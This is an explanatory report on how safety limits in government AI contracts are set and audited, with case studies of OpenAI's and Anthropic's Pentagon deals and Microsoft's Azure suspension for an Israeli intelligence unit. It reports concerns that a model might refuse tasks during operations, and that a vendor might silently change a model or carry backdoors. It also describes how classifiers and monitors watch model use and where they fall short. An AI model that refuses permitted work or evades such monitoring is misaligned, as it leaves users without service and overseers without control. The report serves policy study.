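# Contractual and technical safety limits in government AI deals, and how each can be audited

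## Contract terms, technical safeguards and what an audit checks

Governments buy access to large AI models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, from a small number of private companies. Those companies forbid certain uses of their models. A military or an intelligence service may have legal authority to do what the company forbids, so the two sides have to settle which prohibitions survive the sale and how either of them would learn of a breach. In the United States this became a public quarrel in early 2026, when Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, refused to drop two prohibitions that the Department of Defense wanted removed. (The Trump administration calls it the Department of War; its common name is the Pentagon.)

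A safety carve-out is an exception that forbids some uses within an otherwise broad permission. A *contractual limit* is a carve-out written as a promise in a contract, a licence or a usage policy, which is the vendor's published rules on what customers may do with its product. The promise does not itself prevent the forbidden use. A *technical limit* is a carve-out enforced by the trained model, the filters around it, or where and how the system is deployed. Deals often combine the two. Some also contain an "any lawful use" term, which lets the government use the system for any purpose the law allows. Whether a carve-out still applies alongside such a term depends on the wording.

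### One prohibition in four forms

Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid mass domestic surveillance, which is a government's large-scale monitoring of its own population. The prohibition can be a contract clause, a refusal trained into the model, a filter, or a restriction on where the model runs and who may use it.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces a contractual limit on domestic surveillance. On March 2, 2026, two days after announcing its Pentagon deal, OpenAI published added wording under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". Another sentence extends the ban to personal data that the government buys from commercial sellers. These terms would not stop an analyst from typing a prohibited request. If OpenAI learned of it, its stated remedy would be to terminate the agreement.

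A usage policy sets similar limits for customers in general. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits tracking people without their consent through their location, communications or associations, and it covers the analysis of data already collected. Anthropic can update the policy or agree different terms with a government. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) allows selected agencies to carry out foreign intelligence analysis but keeps the ban on domestic surveillance.

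To train a limit into a model, the vendor first writes down how it wants the model to behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists mass surveillance among the harms that its models should never facilitate. Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long statement of intended values and behaviour that, by its own account, plays a crucial role in training. A passage quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (California Law Review) directs Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even when the request comes from Anthropic. Training adjusts the model's numerical parameters until it tends to decline such requests, but a differently worded request may still get through.

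A classifier is a separate model that labels requests or answers as allowed or forbidden. The operator runs it beside the main model and can have the system block forbidden text at once or flag it for a person to review later. Anthropic describes real-time safeguards that block some outputs and monitoring that can lead to a warning, slower service or suspension. OpenAI calls the safeguards around its model its "safety stack" and claims full discretion over it in the Pentagon deal, including the right to run and update classifiers.

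Deployment restrictions limit where the model runs and who has an account. The Pentagon deal is cloud-only, so OpenAI does not install its models on drones or other equipment in the field. OpenAI also says the Pentagon assured it that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use the service without a new agreement. That assurance remains a contractual limit until someone enforces it by refusing to open accounts for those agencies.

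| Form | Who carries it out | When it acts | Who can change it | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clause | The buyer's staff, by obeying it | After a breach, through termination or a dispute | Both parties, by amendment; the vendor alone, for a usage policy that no contract has fixed | The text, and nothing about actual use |
| Trained refusal | The model | Before a forbidden answer exists | Anyone able to retrain the model, usually the vendor | A declined request in the log, if someone keeps a log |
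| Classifier | The operator of the filter | Before the answer arrives, or later if it only flags | The operator, at any time | Labels, blocks and flags, for the cases it catches |
| Deployment restriction | The vendor and the cloud host | Before any request | The vendor and host, by installing the model elsewhere or opening accounts | Installation records and account lists |

Restricting where a model runs helps prevent some uses much more than others. OpenAI cites cloud-only deployment as one reason its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons, which it says would need a model on the device itself. To explain why the Pentagon cannot use the models for mass surveillance, OpenAI instead cites the safety stack, the contract and existing law. Cloud-only deployment would do little to prevent such surveillance, since a model in a data centre can be used to search purchased location records.

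### How US agencies buy AI

The type of contract determines how freely the parties can set limits and what they can do about a breach. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, describes the main types in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). Most federal AI purchases follow the commercial-product rules in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for contracts. Negotiations then start from the vendor's standard terms, including its usage policy. An agency can ask for broader rights, but the vendor has to agree and will often want something in return.

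Other agencies get AI as an add-on to office software they already license, or order it through a master agreement negotiated by the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency. Either way, the agency has little power to change the terms. The regulation also allows fully negotiated contracts, in which an agency could write detailed requirements on transparency and use, but agencies tend to avoid these for AI because the process is slow.

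The Pentagon has relied heavily on other transaction agreements, which are more flexible because they sit outside the regulation, and which are used mainly for research and prototypes. The terms are whatever the two sides negotiate. In 2025 the department used these agreements to award up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Washington Technology. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed people who run AI firms and found that they also preferred negotiated, collaborative contracts to fixed requirements.

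Under a standard procurement contract, a vendor in a dispute must normally keep performing and seek relief afterwards, usually money, under the Contract Disputes Act. Other transaction agreements are more flexible, but they fall outside that Act, so a dispute process exists only if the parties wrote one in (Tillipman 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*). OpenAI has not disclosed which type of contract it signed. A vendor may also have no direct contract with the government covering a particular use. Claude reached classified military networks inside software from Palantir, a defence contractor. In such an arrangement, what the vendor can enforce may depend on a separate commercial agreement between the vendor and the contractor.

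In principle, a buyer can use procurement to demand evidence as well as software. Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* argues that states can turn legal and policy aims into concrete technical and contractual requirements before a system enters service. But Washington Technology notes that commercial purchasing methods make it hard for the government to obtain audit rights, just as they make it hard for vendors to enforce their restrictions.

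### Who checks whom

Limits on use bind the government, so the vendor has reason to check how the government uses the system. The government, in turn, has reason to check whether the vendor's safeguards work as promised. Outsiders, chiefly courts, Congress and the press, may want to check both. They all face the difficulty that the party being checked often holds the evidence.

A vendor's evidence of how its model is used is the record of requests and answers, which it can generally see on its own commercial service. Classified networks are separate from the public internet and open only to people with security clearances, so the vendor can't see the record there unless the government agrees to let cleared vendor staff or vendor-run software examine it. Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026) reports that Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April 2026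 that it had no visibility into its models, no technical control over them and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed them. Anthropic had a reason to stress this, because it was contesting the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier on security grounds. Newsday described the filing as an attempt to debunk the government's case. But if the statement is accurate, Anthropic also cannot directly check whether the Pentagon has kept to the company's usage limits.

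A cloud host can keep a vendor from seeing evidence of how its model is used, even without a classified network. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from several companies through its Bedrock service. AWS says it copies each vendor's model into an account that the vendor cannot enter, and that the vendor has no access to the logs or to customers' requests and answers. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps requests and answers for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 models for up to 30 days and may have its own staff review them, because Anthropic made human review a condition of access. AWS does not pass these records on to Anthropic. For some other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, AWS retains nothing, so a later investigator would have no records to request from it. These rules apply to the general service, and AWS may handle classified regions differently.

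OpenAI claims much better visibility. It says its architecture will let it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects the limits, through classifiers it runs itself and engineers with security clearances. The company has not published enough of the contract or the architecture for anyone else to confirm this. In its later *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, OpenAI is more cautious and accepts that its visibility in highly sensitive environments "may appropriately be limited".

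When the government does the checking, the vendor has the information advantage. It knows how it trained the model, which classifiers it runs and when it last changed them. The buyer can always do black-box testing, which means sending the system requests and counting the refusals, and Anthropic's court filing pointed out that the Pentagon can test models before deployment. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) identifies two weaknesses in the buyer's position. The first, "audit asymmetry", is that a buyer with only the vendor's documents and black-box access may be unable to reconstruct why the system refused or altered an answer. The second, "version drift", is that the vendor can update the model or its safeguards after the buyer has tested them. The paper's argument is conceptual, with no experiment, and Wei and Shu worry more about vendors constraining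 states than about states misusing models, but both points hold whichever worry one shares. A test result applies only to the version tested, so a buyer needs the right either to freeze that version or to test again.

Outsiders usually lack access to the usage records and the deployed system, and often to the full contract. After OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced stricter surveillance terms in March 2026, The Intercept (2026) wrote that the company's muddled messages had only raised more questions. Reporters could examine the wording OpenAI chose to publish, but could not see whether another clause qualified it.

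### The four needs of an audit

An audit checks a stated limit against evidence. It requires a readable standard, access to the evidence, a checker competent to assess it, and a consequence if the check fails. OpenAI lists similar requirements when it calls for overseers with "appropriate authority, expertise, and access".

A standard is readable if the checker can obtain it and can tell a breach from permitted use. The second condition can depend on small differences in wording. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI's usage policy restricted the "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which might leave room for monitoring that the law authorises, whereas Anthropic's restriction was broader. The word "intentionally" in the Pentagon contract creates a similar problem. Tillipman points out that, without a definition of domestic surveillance, the parties could argue over whether the ban covers information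 about Americans produced as a by-product of another task. OpenAI published a fuller definition in July 2026. It covers, among other things, using AI to infer sensitive traits about identifiable people and then disadvantage them, and retaliating against people for exercising their rights. But that definition is in a company document, and it also bans "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring, so the checker must again work out what the law authorises.

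Evidence is hardest to obtain for a *purpose-defined limit*, which depends on why someone uses the system or whom they use it on. An analyst might paste in a year of a man's phone contacts, travel bookings and web visits and ask for a summary of whom he meets and where. If the man is a foreign official abroad and the agency collected the records under a valid intelligence authority, the work may be lawful and within the contract. If he is an American citizen whom the agency is watching because he organised a protest, the same request may be forbidden surveillance. As an example of what such records can reveal, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, describes an agency inferring a person's ties to a particular mosque from website visits, social media follows and location data.

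The words that reach the model could be identical in both cases. The cases differ in the man's nationality, the legal authority for collecting his records and the analyst's reason for asking, which are in a case file or known only to the analyst. A classifier strict enough to stop the second request would also stop the first, which an "any lawful use" term may entitle the government to make. Asking analysts to state a purpose helps only if they answer truthfully. One summary is also not "mass" surveillance, and the scale becomes visible only when someone counts requests across many users and months. A ban on instructions for making a nerve agent is easier to enforce because the request usually reveals the forbidden subject.

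Checking the surveillance clause competently would require a security clearance, knowledge of surveillance law and enough technical skill to interpret logs and test results. Few people have all three, and the number in government may be falling. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on the Pentagon's AI strategy, describes retirements, buyouts and staff cuts that are depleting the federal purchasing workforce. Gledhill, in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, warned that the annual defence bill then before Congress would roll back requirements to test whether contractors' products work as promised. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* announced an initiative to help oversight bodies build expertise and tools. That could be useful, though OpenAI is a vendor whose own safeguards those bodies may one day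 have to examine.

What happens after an audit finds a problem depends on who found it. A government that finds a safeguard defective before deployment can refuse the system or demand a repair, if its contract gives it that right. A vendor that discovers forbidden use can complain, bring a claim or terminate. Tillipman observes that termination comes after the conduct has occurred and ends permitted uses too, so a vendor has to be willing to lose the whole contract over one breach. Outsiders have to act through a court, a legislature or public pressure. By Tillipman's account, public backlash rather than formal legal review produced the March amendment to OpenAI's surveillance clause.

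### Are contractual limits harder to audit?

OpenAI argues that the limits in its Pentagon deal are "more enforceable" than those of rivals that it says rely mainly on usage policies. It cites its cloud-only deployment, safety stack and cleared staff. The argument rests on a wider claim that contractual limits are harder to audit than technical ones. Although OpenAI has a commercial interest in this claim, there is a decent case for it. A buyer can test a refusal or a classifier by sending a thousand forbidden requests and counting how many get through. A contract clause can't be tested this way, so the vendor has to wait for a breach and then find evidence of it in records that the buyer or a cloud host controls. Tillipman, who has no product to sell, likewise concludes that enforcement depends in practice on the technical controls a vendor can maintain after deployment.

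The best objection is that a lawyer can read a contract to establish what the parties promised, and a judge can interpret the disputed words and order a remedy. A trained model's parameters contain no sentence about surveillance that an inspector could look up, and a test shows only how one version answered one set of requests. OpenAI partly concedes this in its account of its approach to the Model Spec, where it says that some of its public commitments concern training intent and deployment constraints, which go beyond directly measurable behaviour. A buyer could therefore test a model extensively without learning whether the company had kept those commitments.

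The objection is strong on the first thing an audit needs and weaker on the others. Reading a promise does not show whether anyone kept it. A contract can also create a remedy that would not otherwise exist. Washington Technology explains that OpenAI could not normally sue over violations of other people's constitutional rights, but it could treat the same conduct as a breach of its own agreement. To do so, OpenAI would need to know about the conduct, which again depends on the usage records. It would also need a forum to hear the claim, and an other transaction agreement may not provide one.

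Comparisons between contractual and technical limits can mislead because the two tend to cover different prohibitions. Companies often leave limits that depend on the user's purpose to contracts, since filters handle them badly, and build filters for forbidden subjects that are visible in the text. A contractual ban on surveillance may then look harder to audit than a classifier for weapons recipes, when much of the difference comes from the subject. A fair comparison would apply both kinds of limit to the same prohibition. On mass surveillance, a classifier would give the vendor some evidence that a clause alone would not, but neither could establish why an analyst wanted a summary. The claim would be weaker if a vendor with little more than a usage policy established a breach and acted on it, or if a buyer with a written promise of technical safeguards could not check them.

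## Microsoft and the Israeli military: how a usage limit came to be enforced

In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense. Seven weeks earlier, journalists had reported that Israeli military intelligence kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Microsoft acted under its ordinary terms of service, so the case shows how far a vendor can enforce a contractual limit without looking at what the customer stores.

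### What the terms prohibited

Israel's Ministry of Defense bought software, professional services, Azure storage and AI services, including translation, in what Microsoft (2025) called a standard commercial relationship. The ministry was therefore subject to Microsoft's Acceptable Use Policy and its code of conduct for AI services, which apply to every customer. In May 2025 Microsoft summarised them as requiring human oversight and access controls, and as forbidding uses that harm people or affect them in ways the law prohibits, but did not mention surveillance in that summary.

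The AI code was more specific. A July 2025 version banned unlawful surveillance and, separately, ongoing surveillance or persistent tracking of a person without valid consent. But that code covers AI services, and an archive of audio files needs only storage. The Acceptable Use Policy presumably governed the ministry's storage. Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Vision Face API* describes that policy as covering illegal uses and uses that violate other people's rights. A military that considers its interception lawful could argue that it breaks neither rule.

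On August 15, 2025, after the allegation had become public, Microsoft said its standard terms prohibited customers from using Azure to store phone calls obtained through broad or mass surveillance of civilians.

### The first review

The Associated Press (AP) reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products had soared after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. AP also linked several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, and said the military used Azure to compile, transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, according to a later AP story in SecurityWeek, *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*.

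Microsoft examined the reports internally and hired an outside firm for more fact-finding. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. On May 15 Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken the company's terms. In the same statement, Microsoft acknowledged that it had sold advanced AI and cloud services to the Israeli military during the war, as Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025) reported for AP.

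Microsoft said it could not see how customers use its software on their own servers and devices, and that it could not see the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supply. Both caveats concern systems outside Azure, but the phone recordings were reportedly on Azure, where Microsoft supplies and bills for the storage. Microsoft did not say in its May statement whether the reviewers had looked at anything the ministry kept there.

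In the weeks after October 7, Microsoft gave Israel emergency help to find hostages. It reviewed those requests individually, approving some and denying others. Nothing in Microsoft's account suggests that it reviewed the ministry's ordinary purchases this way.

### The August report

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call published a joint investigation. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on leaked internal Microsoft documents. It describes a segregated area of Azure customised for Unit 8200. According to the investigation, the unit could previously store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, but with Azure it began storing the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank.

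The leaked documents suggest that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The journalists could not tell how much of this belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza, and several said it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

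How much Microsoft knew is in dispute. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that the unit never formally explained the project to executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary, but did tell them that it had run out of server space and that the files were audio. "It's pretty clear what it is," the source said. Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity and that it had never been aware of civilian surveillance or the collection of calls using its services. The Israeli military said it complies with international law, and later denied that Microsoft had ever helped it store or process data. That denial seems to conflict with what Microsoft found in its own records.

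### The second review and its evidence

Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm, to investigate the new allegations. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft president Brad Smith told employees on September 25 that the investigators had worked from the company's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. He said Microsoft had not accessed the ministry's content at any point.

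The records supported "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled specified subscriptions while the review was under way. According to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms. Microsoft has not published any reply from the ministry.

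These are the kinds of evidence that could bear on the allegation:

| Evidence | What it could show | What it would leave open | Did the review use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing and storage records | How much the ministry stored, where, and which AI services it used | Whether the files were phone calls, and whose | Yes |
| Microsoft's emails and internal documents | What the customer told Microsoft staff | Whether the customer told them the real purpose | Yes |
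| The stored files | Whether they were phone calls, and from how many people | The legal authority for collecting them | No |
| The ministry's explanation | The purpose and legal basis it claimed | Whether the claims were true | Microsoft invited one but has published none |

Smith said that Microsoft does not access customers' content "in this type of investigation". He described privacy as a fundamental right and said that customers' trust in it has business value. A bank or a foreign government would hesitate to use Azure if a newspaper allegation could lead Microsoft to read its files. But Microsoft's commitment not to read files also protects customers who break the rules. Here it protected the ministry's confidentiality, possibly at the expense of the Palestinians whose calls were reportedly in the files and who had no contract with Microsoft.

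Smith thanked the Guardian because its outside sources had information that, he said, Microsoft could not access under its privacy commitments. He did not claim that the company lacked the technical means to look.

Without the files, Microsoft could not fully establish a breach. AP reported that Smith had said the review found evidence of use that violated the terms, but his own wording was narrower. He said that the evidence supported parts of the reporting and that Microsoft was taking steps to ensure compliance. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) notes that it is still unknown what the ministry stored on Azure and how it used the material in operations. Microsoft had enough evidence to justify a suspension under its own terms, but a court might have wanted more to find a breach.

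### Detection was the main failure

The limit was clear enough for Microsoft to enforce, but its general wording may have weakened the first review. A reviewer asking whether Azure had been used to harm people in Gaza might look for links to airstrikes and overlook an archive of phone calls. In August, Microsoft explained how it interpreted the limit, which left little doubt about what it considered forbidden.

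Microsoft failed to detect the violation for much longer. The unit had reportedly been storing calls on Azure since 2022, and Microsoft acted only after the press supplied a detailed account. Customer confidentiality explains part of the delay, but the second review found its evidence in Microsoft's own records without opening any customer files, and at least some of those records must have existed during the first review. Microsoft said that the Guardian had raised "additional and precise allegations", so investigators now knew which country's data centres to check and what kind of use to look for. A routine check of storage and billing records for military customers might have prompted the same questions earlier.

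Microsoft's own staff may have had some of the missing information. The Decoder's *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief* cites the Israeli newspaper Globes, which reported that the company had investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems. The leaked documents also recorded daily contact between Microsoft's engineers and Unit 8200. If local staff knew or suspected what the files were, headquarters could have learned this from them without breaking any promise to the customer.

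Surveillance carried out with a language model could be even harder to detect. Storing millions of calls takes a lot of space, which the vendor bills for. Asking a model to summarise one person's movements adds almost nothing to the bill, so billing data would offer far fewer clues than it did here. Neither Smith's notice nor the final report mentions any automated alert of the kind a vendor-run classifier might produce.

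Once Microsoft had evidence, it could switch off the services because they ran in its own data centres. It could not have done this with software on the ministry's machines. Unlike a vendor under a standard US procurement contract, it also did not have to keep providing the services until a dispute was resolved.

The suspension was narrow. Microsoft did not name the unit and would not tell AP how it would stop the military from moving the work to any of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. An anonymous Israeli security official told AP that the decision did "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. Hossam Nasr, an organiser of the employee protests and one of more than a dozen employees who were fired or arrested, called the move unprecedented but said that most of the contract remained intact.

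The Guardian later reported that the unit appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands after the August investigation, and that sources said it planned to transfer the data to Amazon Web Services. If so, Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance but did not stop it. Microsoft also could no longer examine the files, even if it later decided to review customer content.

### Project Nimbus and the power to suspend

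AWS may have less freedom to suspend service than Microsoft had. In 2021 Amazon and Google signed a $1.2 billion agreement, known as Project Nimbus, to provide cloud computing to Israel's government agencies and military. Microsoft is not part of it. A joint investigation by the same three outlets, republished by The Wire, reported that the contract prohibits both companies from restricting how Israel uses their products, even if that use breaches their terms of service. The investigation relied on leaked Israeli Finance Ministry documents, including a finalised version of the contract.

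A term like that would make the rest of an audit largely pointless. Amazon or Google could have a clear usage policy and strong evidence that Israel had broken it, yet have no contractual right to cut off the service. Anyone who read only the published policy would also overestimate what the vendor could enforce. Microsoft could suspend services because the ministry had bought them on standard terms, but a buyer with more bargaining power may be able to get that right removed from the contract.

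The second reported demand, according to Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts*, is that the company send Israel a payment when a foreign authority obtains Israeli data and forbids the company to disclose the request. The amount identifies the authority's country. The payment could therefore alert Israel to an inquiry that a prosecutor wanted to keep secret.

According to +972 Magazine, a 2022 Israeli Justice Ministry opinion warned that French and German supply-chain laws could lead to court orders restricting cloud services to Israel. Google and Amazon denied legal wrongdoing in statements to Android Authority. Those denials don't settle whether the reported terms exist, because a contract could contain them without either company breaking the law. The public evidence for the terms comes from leaks and unnamed sources.

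### What Microsoft changed

Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left in May 2026 after the internal investigation. Several managers in the subsidiary's governance division reportedly left too, and Microsoft temporarily put its French subsidiary in charge. *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reported the end of the inquiry on June 4. Covington's factual findings had not changed since September, and Microsoft's summary did not mention the departures.

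Microsoft said it would improve its human rights checks before signing national security contracts and revisit its policies when a project or the political situation changes. It also promised staff better guidance on acceptable use. Employees can now report concerns anonymously through a channel called "Trusted Technology Review", which Smith had announced the previous autumn.

Checks before signing will help most when the customer is candid about its plans. The leaked documents do not appear to state the ultimate goal of Unit 8200's project, so a reviewer would have had to ask what the audio files were and judge whether to believe the answer. The reporting channel might have worked better, since some employees were in daily contact with the unit, but only if those employees were willing and legally free to speak.

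That freedom may be limited for employees with foreign security clearances, and Microsoft is also reviewing how it oversees them. OpenAI counts clearances as an aid to checking the Pentagon, but they can also hinder a vendor's oversight if they require its staff to keep the customer's secrets from their own headquarters.

Microsoft announced no new right to inspect government customers' content or audit clause for their contracts, but it said it would re-examine what triggers extra due diligence. Those triggers could include a sudden rise in a military customer's storage, but Microsoft gave no details. In a joint letter published in Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025), rights groups had asked Microsoft to re-examine all its contracts with Israeli authorities. The final summary describes no such review.

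A regulator could go further than Microsoft's investigators did. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties has complained to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, alleging that the processing of Palestinians' data on Azure facilitated war crimes, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. European data protection law lets regulators demand access to personal data that a company holds, so Microsoft's promises to its customer would restrict the Commission less than they restricted the investigators. But if the unit has already moved the recordings, the Commission may find little more than the business records that Covington examined.

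## Anthropic and the Pentagon: usage limits written into a contract

Anthropic prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon ran the models on systems that Anthropic could not see into. Anthropic therefore had less to search than Microsoft, which could check its own billing records and emails when it investigated the Israeli military's use of Azure. The lawsuits that followed Anthropic and the Pentagon's early 2026 dispute showed how the limits worked and who could have checked them.

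The most detailed account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on August 27. It draws on the two sides' emails, their sworn statements and the administrative record, the file an agency submits to justify its decision.

### The agreement and the government models

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national security customers, through platforms run by Anthropic's partners. That July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement to bring AI into the department's work. It was one of the four prototype awards of 2025, each of which allows the department to spend up to $200 million.

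Both limits were in place when the Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 the government also certified Claude for its most sensitive unclassified work. Judge Lin found no sign that the department considered the limits a security risk at that stage.

### Where the two limits stood

Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude through training, real-time monitoring and a usage policy. Claude Gov has weaker versions of some of these protections, as Judge Lin's findings show:

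| Safeguard | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov | What Anthropic could check after delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Makes the model likelier to follow human values and intentions | Anthropic trains these models too | Nothing beyond what it knew before delivery |
| Real-time monitoring | Detects activity that Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores for prompts but cannot intervene | Nothing, since it can read neither the scores nor the prompts |
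| Usage policy | General rules for customers | Fewer restrictions, but both disputed bans | The wording, but not whether anyone followed it |

Anthropic had relaxed its usage policy considerably for the Pentagon. By January 2026 the policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

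The Pentagon's platform partners had agreed to this policy, so the limits applied to the military through another company's contract. Judge Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. She did not quote any clause of the July agreement, so it is unclear whether that agreement also contained the two bans.

Her order also does not identify any refusal trained into Claude Gov that corresponds to either ban. Such a refusal would be hard to build because both bans depend on facts that may not appear in a request. For example, a request to identify a vehicle in an image reads the same whether an officer will review the answer or a weapon will act on it.

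### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the remaining restrictions but kept the two bans.

In a January 9, 2026 memorandum on the department's AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in all of the department's contracts for AI services. Anthropic now needed an exception to a department-wide rule, which is harder to get than a concession in one negotiation.

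Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, traded draft contract language from December until early March. On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses.

Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. He said he might instead obtain Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Judge Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

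Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that this contractor ban had no statutory basis.

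### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's first argument, as Judge Lin summarised it in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, was that the department, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. Unlike a supplier, which answers to its owners, commanders answer to an elected president and to Congress. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors and that none of them would ever hold a veto over it.

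The department denied wanting to do either thing Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

On that account, the two bans should not have hindered the Pentagon, but someone would still have had to decide whether an operation counted as "mass" surveillance, or whether a weapon with a distant human supervisor was autonomous. Michael said that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to seek an exception to one of the bans. An officer facing an incoming attack would hardly have time to call and wait for an answer.

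In his risk memo, Michael described this as Anthropic claiming "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Judge Lin treated it as an offer to make exceptions and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond the usage policy. The two descriptions are compatible because a company that can grant exceptions can also refuse them.

The second argument was about reliability. People can die if a model refuses a task during an operation, even if its maker meant no harm. Michael also warned that Anthropic might deliberately disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation, and that the model's performance might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data. He wrote that the department would be relying on a black box that might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

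Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, defended its position after the August ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he wrote that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that Judge Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses.

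The argument about reliability is strong against refusals trained into a model but weak against a contract clause, which cannot make a model stop answering. The two disputed bans were clauses, so to treat them as an operational danger, the Pentagon had to show that Anthropic could change the model's behaviour to enforce them. Much of the litigation concerned whether Anthropic could do this.

### Anthropic's case

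Anthropic argued that legality was too weak a standard for surveillance. Amodei wrote to Michael that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". He also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

Parnell had ruled out illegal surveillance, but Anthropic was worried about surveillance that the law might permit because legislators had not foreseen what AI could do with the data. Both sides could therefore oppose "mass surveillance" and still disagree about which operations were acceptable. An "any lawful use" term is also harder for a vendor to apply than its own policy. Anthropic can read its policy, but whether a secret programme is lawful may depend on legal opinions the company will never see.

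Anthropic's argument about weapons was mainly technical. It said Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. In a January 15 email, Amodei told Michael that Anthropic had based the proposed limits on its knowledge of how these models fail and was not second-guessing the military's expertise. That argument should weaken as models become more reliable, while the surveillance argument would get stronger because a better model can extract more information from the same data.

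Amodei also said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation or tried to restrict its technology case by case. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Besides its technical reasons, Anthropic told the court that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created it. A government can reasonably object to a supplier's convictions shaping what its forces may do. The ordinary response is to buy from someone else, which Judge Lin said the Pentagon was free to do.

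### What Anthropic could see

Anthropic told the appeals court in April that it could not see its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, and the government did not dispute this in California. However, Claude Gov's monitor produces risk scores, which provide a record of use. An inspector with a clearance and access to the scores could look for clusters of worrying prompts and then ask what the users had been doing. The scores alone would not establish anyone's purpose, and Anthropic cannot read them.

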